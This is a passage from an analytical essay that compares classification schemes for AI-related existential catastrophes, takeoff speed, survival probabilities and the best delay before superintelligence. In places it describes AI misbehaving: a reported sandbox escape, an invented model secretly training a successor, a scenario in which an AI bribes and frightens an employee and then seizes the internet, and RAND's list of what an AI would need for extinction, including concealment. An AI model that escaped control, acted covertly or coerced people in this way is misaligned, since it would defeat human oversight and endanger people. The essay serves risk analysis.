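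AI did not reach human level in 2023, but the survey's date of 2061 now looks late. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The survey asked about all tasks, including physical ones, but that difference does not easily explain a gap of more than 30 years.

Some events have not followed the order of the stages. Turchin and Denkenberger thought self-improvement would begin at about human level, probably with help from the AI's makers. METR found AI already speeding up research at Anthropic while models still fell short of Epoch AI's staff standard. An AI agent had also escaped from a sandbox at OpenAI, although the grid places such an escape after an AI has turned against its creators. The stages describe a single AI developing over time, whereas the improvement at Anthropic comes from the company's staff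 and a succession of models.

Turchin and Denkenberger also estimated how far apart competing takeoffs would be. They assumed that about 100 teams would succeed at evenly spaced times over two years:

730 days / 100 ≈ 7 days

A week might be too short for the leader to test its improvements and gain a decisive advantage, so several takeoffs could happen at once. But only about ten main players were counted. If only those ten could succeed, the average gap between them would be 73 days. On the 41-month growth curve used earlier, a lead of about that length eventually becomes very large.

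### Four ways to start a takeoff

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classifies dangerous AI by whether it became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause was deliberate, a mistake, the AI's surroundings or its own self-modification. It has no class for takeoff speed. *The AI risk repository* (2024) uses Yampolskiy's taxonomy as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

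A takeoff through self-improvement seems to belong in the last of Yampolskiy's four causes. But a person may have ordered the AI to improve itself, which would make the cause deliberate. The timing is also unclear if a company uses its best model for research but never releases it. The model would already be in use, though outsiders might say the company hadn't deployed it.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use four similar causes. They divide the risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AI. A rapid takeoff could begin with any of these, as some invented examples show:

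| Source | Type of cause | How a rapid takeoff could begin |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | A government that wants to dominate its rivals steals a research model and orders it to improve itself as fast as possible |
| AI race | Structural | A company would prefer to finish its safety tests, but automates its research now because a competitor is about to |
| Organisational failure | Accidental | Staff give an automated research system far more chips than they intended, and nobody notices |
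| Rogue AI | Internal | A model secretly uses its company's chips to train a more capable successor |

The growth equation includes research effort and software quality but not motives, so all four takeoffs could follow the same curve. They would still need different kinds of prevention. Better security might stop the theft, while the competing companies would need an agreement.

All four sources can be dangerous without a takeoff. Terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect an AI race to push people into handing decisions to AI until they lose control. Their AI race category therefore includes both a rapid takeoff and a slow loss of human influence.

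### Intent and outcome

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. It sorts them first by whether anyone intended to kill, and then sorts the intentional ones by whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals or an AI. A scenario that fits several classes goes in the earliest one, and AI comes last. If a government and an AI both meant to kill people, the scenario would therefore go in the class for states, and the classification would omit the AI's intention.

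Every such event fits somewhere in the scheme, but we can infer little from its class about how fast it happened. In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario, language models take over business correspondence by 2026, robots gain legal rights, and soon after 2030 they do nearly all paid work. Solar panels replace farmland because machines need electricity rather than food, and most of the remaining people starve. This is much like gradual disempowerment, except that people lose most of their influence within a few years.

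In one scenario for intentional killing by AI, AIs gain power suddenly but exterminate people more slowly. A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee of another company into copying a more general AI for it. The two AIs then seize the internet and many of the world's robots. They win a war with the help of human allies, keep the survivors entertained, and kill them only after building an economy that doesn't need people. The jump in ability comes from stealing the more general AI, so it doesn't require repeated self-improvement.

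*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, but speed isn't one of the seven dimensions it uses to describe them. It distinguishes them mainly by describing sudden loss as a linear chain of events involving a single AI, and gradual loss as involving many agents and feedback. If several companies' AIs took off in the same month, any resulting loss of control would be sudden but would match neither description.

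Calling sudden loss "linear" is also odd, because recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop. The label probably comes from the paper's causal chain, which starts with an AI that is already superintelligent and so leaves out the takeoff. The paper's historical example of gradual loss is the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares before prices rebounded, all in under half an hour. Traders had taken years to adopt the algorithms involved, which shows that a dangerous dependence can build up slowly and still cause damage within minutes.

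*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) distinguishes three final outcomes similar to Ord's: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Each needs its own argument, because evidence that an AI could destroy the world's institutions doesn't show that it could kill every survivor, or that the survivors could never rebuild. The outcomes can also overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added.

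### Classifying the ways people survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the usual approach and classify the ways in which humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. They describe four "survival stories":

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it so powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
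- Some AI has destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

They argue that this puts more of the burden of proof on optimists. Expecting humanity to survive requires speculating about the future, just as expecting AI to kill everyone does, and each of these four survival stories has problems. A ban, for example, would have to last for thousands of years despite the rewards for breaking it.

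Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of that is

P(barriers fail) × P(ban fails) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary people, whose estimates of each safeguard's chance of success are:

| | Barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
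|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose someone gives barriers and bans together an 80% chance of preventing extremely powerful AI. To put the risk below 5%, that person must also believe that alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. This calculation is a useful check on claims that the risk is negligible, but whether 75% is too high depends on the arguments about alignment and oversight.

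"Destruction" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes political control by AI that leaves people free in their personal lives. A comfortable form of gradual disempowerment could therefore count as survival.

### Testing the calculation

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that estimating the risk from a list of survival stories gives an upper bound, because any story missing from the list would lower the estimate. Calculations like Carlsmith's instead give an answer that is too low if they leave out any route to catastrophe. Dung recommends combining the two methods, but their results are hard to compare directly because Carlsmith's estimate runs only to 2070.

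Dung thinks one story missing from the list is a world with many superhuman AIs, in which aligned ones restrain the rest. In *Responses to Critics* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth story and agree that the method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the overestimate is large. The bound applies only to destruction by extremely powerful AI, so it excludes a nuclear war brought on by an AI race before anyone built such a system, which they acknowledge is possible.

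Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment* (2025) disputes Cappelen and colleagues' reasons for expecting powerful AI to fight humanity destructively. Svarc points out that countries often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another partly because their power is comparable, which might not be true of people and a superintelligence. The reply is strongest for a rapid takeoff, since a slower one would give people more time to build up defences.

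*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) questions the 50% figures. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of the possible oversight methods depend on alignment, oversight has a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, and the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Cappelen and colleagues' formula allows for this, because it uses the chance of oversight working after alignment has failed. But people may still enter 50% without considering how that failure affects oversight.

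Takeoff speed could cause a bigger error of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientific barriers have a 50% chance of failing and that a fast and a slow takeoff are then equally likely. In a fast takeoff, the ban, alignment and oversight each have a 90% chance of failing. In a slow one, each has a 10% chance. Each safeguard fails half the time on average, so someone who multiplied the averages would get 6.25% again. The correct answer is

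0.5 × (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³) ≈ 18%

The risk is almost three times as high because a fast takeoff weakens all three safeguards at once. If the ban has failed, the takeoff was probably fast, so alignment and oversight have probably failed too.

The safeguards can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Without a disaster, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. Grossi describes the reverse, in which a ban cuts off research funding but AI slowly becomes powerful anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people are less able to understand and oversee it. The calculation can include these effects only if its estimates change with which safeguards people try, so it is better for exposing assumptions than for choosing a policy.

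### A cause, a stage or a speed?

Takeoff is a poor category for classifying catastrophes by cause, because a theft, a race, a mistake or an AI's own decision can start a takeoff, and it need not end badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls recursive improvement a possible "risk amplifier" that is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Recursive improvement could also strengthen defences, so its overall effect on the risk is uncertain.

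Takeoff is by definition a stage, so Turchin and Denkenberger's grid is useful for thinking about what an AI could do at a given point. But the stage could last for decades, and a catastrophe could happen without it. A *rapid* takeoff is hard to survive because AI changes faster than people can respond. If an AI's abilities change significantly every three months and regulators need nine months to assess and respond to each change, three more changes will have arrived by the time they have dealt with one. The same pace would be less dangerous if existing rules already covered the new abilities, or if the company had to wait for approval before using them.

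Classifications of catastrophes should treat "rapid" as a description of speed that can apply to any cause, and should record the cause and the outcome separately. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about decisive and accumulative risks, noting that AIs could gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once.

Speed can still be part of the cause if people act on how fast they expect takeoff to be. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes how AI could make the future seem all-or-nothing to rival governments and so raise the stakes of a conflict between them. A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent lead within months might attack first, which could start a war even if the takeoff never happened.

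## Catastrophes that fall into two classes

A nuclear war started by one government's fear of another's AI would belong on lists of both AI risks and nuclear risks. Such overlaps are common because one pathway to catastrophe can lead into another.

### Links between the pathways

People could use AI to cause a pandemic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls this kind of risk AI-enabled, whereas in an AI-driven risk the system's own decisions cause much of the harm. An AI-enabled attack doesn't require misalignment, because the AI may be doing what its user wants. Making AI more obedient would not prevent such an attack, but restricting access to the AI might.

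A misaligned AI could also use weapons that people already fear. The AI in the race ending of "AI 2027" kills people with biological weapons, and the confined AI in Turchin and Denkenberger's grid creates a catastrophe to escape. Another AI might gain control of nuclear weapons and use them to start a war.

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if people made every decision to launch. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to retaliate after an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could help one country find another's submarines and missiles, and that autonomous weapons could quickly disable the other country's command systems. A country that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have a reason to strike first. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that an AI arms race between two nuclear states could raise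 tensions enough to make a first strike more likely.

Research on uploading could also lead to AI. Scientists trying to copy a brain might learn enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods, before they could emulate a whole person. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, reports his view that this would probably be bad. Such an AI might lack human values and have a design its makers didn't understand.

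These links affect every kind of scheme. A biohacker's use of AI to make viruses falls under AI risk in Turchin and Denkenberger's grid but under engineered pandemics in Ord's list. Under Bostrom's 2013 scheme, a pandemic that kills everyone is extinction if terrorists released the virus, but possibly a flawed realisation if an AI did, because the AI would survive. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme, a pandemic started by an AI is a vector risk while people spread the virus and an agency risk once the AI starts looking for survivors.

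### Could AI cause extinction with existing threats?

In 2025 a team at RAND examined whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample.

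They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team reported that it could neither determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario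 nor rule it out.

Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide emissions would probably leave some places habitable, such as the poles. But industry can produce much more powerful greenhouse gases that last for centuries, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat but is uncertain about what AI would contribute to it.

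The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Koçak and colleagues analyse a sceptic's argument that relies on the last requirement. The sceptic expects superintelligence to arrive before machines can maintain themselves, so a collapse of civilisation would stop the AI and leave some people alive. The argument fails if the AI waits until it has enough robots, as the AI in "AI 2027" does.

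The study covered only extinction, so a permanent AI takeover that left people alive would not count. It also looked mainly at one threat at a time, although according to the report a combination would be more dangerous, and survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The requirement that the AI must want extinction fits the three scenarios but not every route to extinction. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of solar panels replacing farmland, most of the remaining people starve as a side effect. The study is therefore good evidence that killing everyone with known weapons would be hard, but weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do after taking over, when it might have decades to cause extinction.

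### Evidence on AI and biological misuse

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the latest assessment by an international group of experts, found that general-purpose AI can answer technical questions, produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, which lowers the barriers to making biological and chemical weapons. But Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the experts were very uncertain how much this raises the real-world risk, because producing such weapons still involves practical obstacles.

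In 2025, several AI companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. These inconclusive tests are a good reason for caution, but they don't show that a novice with AI could succeed.

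To measure AI's contribution, researchers have to compare people using AI with similar people using ordinary sources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the difference "uplift" and notes that doing better on a written task doesn't prove that someone could do the laboratory work. Koçak and colleagues' analysis includes the sceptical argument that language models add nothing meaningful to what people can already find, and that even capable groups avoid biological weapons because they can't protect themselves. The companies' tests did not confirm the first claim. The second gives little reassurance about an attacker who is willing to die, or about an AI, which can't catch a disease.

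### First and final causes

An analyst can avoid counting an event twice by always sorting by first cause, the event or decision that starts the pathway, or always by final cause, whatever directly brings about the catastrophe. ("Final" here means last in the sequence and has nothing to do with purpose.)

| Event | First cause | Final cause |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen | The terrorists' decision | Pandemic |
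| A misaligned AI releases a pathogen | Loss of control over AI | Pandemic |
| A country attacks after AI locates its rival's submarines | Rivalry between states | Nuclear war |
| Emulation research produces a brain-like AI that takes over | Emulation research | Misaligned AI |
| A government mistakes an exploding asteroid for an attack | Asteroid | Nuclear war |

The first cause shows whom or what to stop, and the final cause shows what to defend against. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would help whether a person or an AI began the attack.

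First causes are harder to identify because a chain of events has no natural beginning. The terrorists used an AI that a company had released, and the company may have released it because it was racing its competitors. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest looking for the main contributor, whose failure or malice directly caused the accident, and concentrating prevention there. In the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car, they focus on the software's ability to recognise pedestrians. But suppose the terrorists could not have made the pathogen without AI, and the AI would have done nothing without them. Stopping either would have prevented the pandemic, so neither is obviously the main contributor.

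An invented example shows how mixing the two rules inflates a total. Suppose that there are four ways an existential catastrophe could happen this century, and that at most one of them will:

| Pathway | Chance | In the AI specialist's total? | In the pandemic specialist's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cause a pandemic without AI | 1% | No | Yes |
| People use AI to cause a pandemic | 1.5% | Yes | Yes |
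| A misaligned AI causes a pandemic | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| A misaligned AI uses other means | 7% | Yes | No |
| Total | 10% | 9% | 3% |

Each specialist's figure is right for their own subject, but the figures add up to 12% because both include the two middle rows. Sorting by first cause gives 2.5% for people and 7.5% for misaligned AI. Sorting by final cause gives 3% for pandemics and 7% for everything else. Either rule gives the correct total of 10%.

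The specialists' overlapping figures are still useful for judging what a policy could achieve. In this example, preventing dangerous AI would remove up to nine percentage points of risk, and perfect defences against engineered pathogens would remove up to three. The two figures add up to more than the total risk because both include the pandemics that either policy could prevent. The defences might remove less than three points, since a misaligned AI could switch to another weapon if pathogens didn't work.

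### State risks and step risks

Bostrom divides risks into two classes by how they depend on time. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, so it grows the longer that condition lasts. A step risk comes from making a transition. Asteroids and eruptions are state risks, and a thousand years of exposure to them is about ten times as dangerous as a century. A rapid AI takeoff is mainly a step risk. Waiting 50 years before making that transition doesn't multiply the danger by 50, and may reduce it if people use the time to make AI safer.

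Treating "AI risk" as a single category hides this difference. AI-enabled pandemics are a state risk, which lasts as long as attackers can get useful AI and defences remain weak. Delaying a takeoff could therefore make it safer but give terrorists more years to use weaker AI. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly expect computer viruses that contain narrow AI to become more dangerous if superintelligence is delayed while vulnerable robots and other hardware spread.

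### How long would it be worth waiting?

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by Binder (2021), weighs the two kinds of risk. It assumes that a successful superintelligence would end all other existential risks, so waiting means continued exposure to them. In a yearly version of the model, if superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe today, and safety research cuts that chance by a tenth each year, the probability of a good outcome after waiting t years is

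(1 − m)^t × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9^t)

where m is the yearly background risk from everything else.

| Years of delay | AI risk at launch | Good outcome if m is 0.1% | Good outcome if m is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 9% | 90.9% | 90.1% |
| 13 | 2.5% | 96.2% | 85.5% |
| 22 | 1.0% | 96.9% | 79.4% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 95.1% | 60.5% |

Another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces AI risk by more than it adds in background risk. At the start, waiting a year lowers AI risk by one percentage point, ten times the 0.1% background risk. Once AI risk has fallen to about 1%, another year lowers it by only 0.1 points, which equals the background risk, so the best delay is about 22 years. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best delay is roughly one year, when AI risk is about 9%.

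Natural hazards give almost no reason to hurry. If they were the only background risk, at Ord's estimate of about one in a million a year, the best delay would be about 87 years. The case against a long delay depends on human-made risks other than AI. Ord's estimates for everything except AI add up to about 9% per century, or 0.09% a year, which is close to the lower rate in the table.

The true rate could be higher. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei argues that some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation spreading visibly through space must be extremely difficult, because astronomers can detect roughly 10²² stars but no such civilisation. If that step is still ahead of humanity, it probably isn't a takeover by superintelligence, because a superintelligence could spread just as visibly. Other dangers that arrive before superintelligence would then be worse than they look.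 But the difficult step may be behind us, for instance if life rarely begins.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2027, the delay would last 13 years. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, it would be worthwhile if it cut AI risk from 10% to below about 8.8%. At 1% a year, even perfectly safe AI in 2040 would not justify the wait, because humanity would have only an 88% chance of surviving until then, compared with a 90% chance of surviving AI in 2027.

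The model also assumes that safety improves steadily during a delay. It might not, if researchers need more capable AI to find and fix safety problems. Meanwhile, chips could keep getting cheaper and more plentiful. *Superintelligence 27* warns that more hardware could make the eventual takeoff faster and allow small, less careful projects to attempt it. A delay that also limited the supply of chips would reduce this danger.

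Binder points out that a country's background risk may differ from humanity's. A government that feared nuclear attack might put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year and be willing to launch superintelligence with a 9% chance of catastrophe, even though humanity as a whole should wait until the chance falls to 1%. Sharing a safety technique that cut AI risk from 12% to 8% could then do harm by leading that government to launch. The harm is greatest if the risk would otherwise have stayed above 9%. If the risk was falling anyway, the government would have launched a few years later without the technique, with a slightly higher chance of catastrophe than 8%.

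### Whose survival counts

The best delay is much shorter for someone who cares only about people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have dangerous surgery, since everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping death rates as low as those of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching it immediately, instead of never, increases life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

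(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This is not the risk at which he recommends launching, because waiting for safer AI may be better than either option. When he includes the timing, the best delay is usually less than ten years. He suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

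Binder's model helps explain the difference. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5% a year, 25 times the background risk of 0.1%. With m set to 2.5%, the model gives a launch threshold of about 20%, so a person facing a 10% risk from AI would not wait.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's result also depends on leaving out future generations, which he does deliberately. He notes that in 2003 he found that very long delays could, in theory, be worthwhile for someone who counts future people and expects the delay to lower existential risk. The pause he suggests requires people to remain in control after reaching the capability, and a rapid takeoff might not leave them time to stop.

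### Should uploads come first?

If uploads arrived before superintelligence, humanity would face two transitions, first to uploads and then to AI. *Superintelligence 27* lists three possible advantages of starting with uploads, but each is doubtful. People understand human minds better than artificial ones, but modified uploads could behave unpredictably. Uploads would inherit human values, but these include cruelty and ambition. Starting with uploads might also produce a slower takeoff, which would give people more time to respond but might leave several powers competing. The later transition to AI could still be safer, because fast, numerous uploads would be closer to the AI in ability than ordinary people are.

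Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to AI has a 10% risk. Uploading has a 3% risk, and uploads could then reduce the risk of the AI transition to 5%. The combined risk is

1 − 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 8%

Uploads first would be slightly safer. But if emulation research had a 20% chance of producing brain-like AI before any upload, and that AI had a 20% risk, the total would rise to

1 − (0.8 × 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 10.3%

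The advantage would disappear, so Bostrom's view that uploads probably reduce the risk of the first transition doesn't settle which order is safer overall.

Timing further weakens the case for uploads. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, so putting uploads first would mean delaying superintelligence by about 20 years. In Binder's model, 20 years of safety research would reduce the AI risk from 10% to 1.2% without uploads. A transition to uploads with a 3% risk would then add more risk than it could remove. Promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who expects both technologies at about the same time, or who doubts that ordinary people could ever make AI safe.
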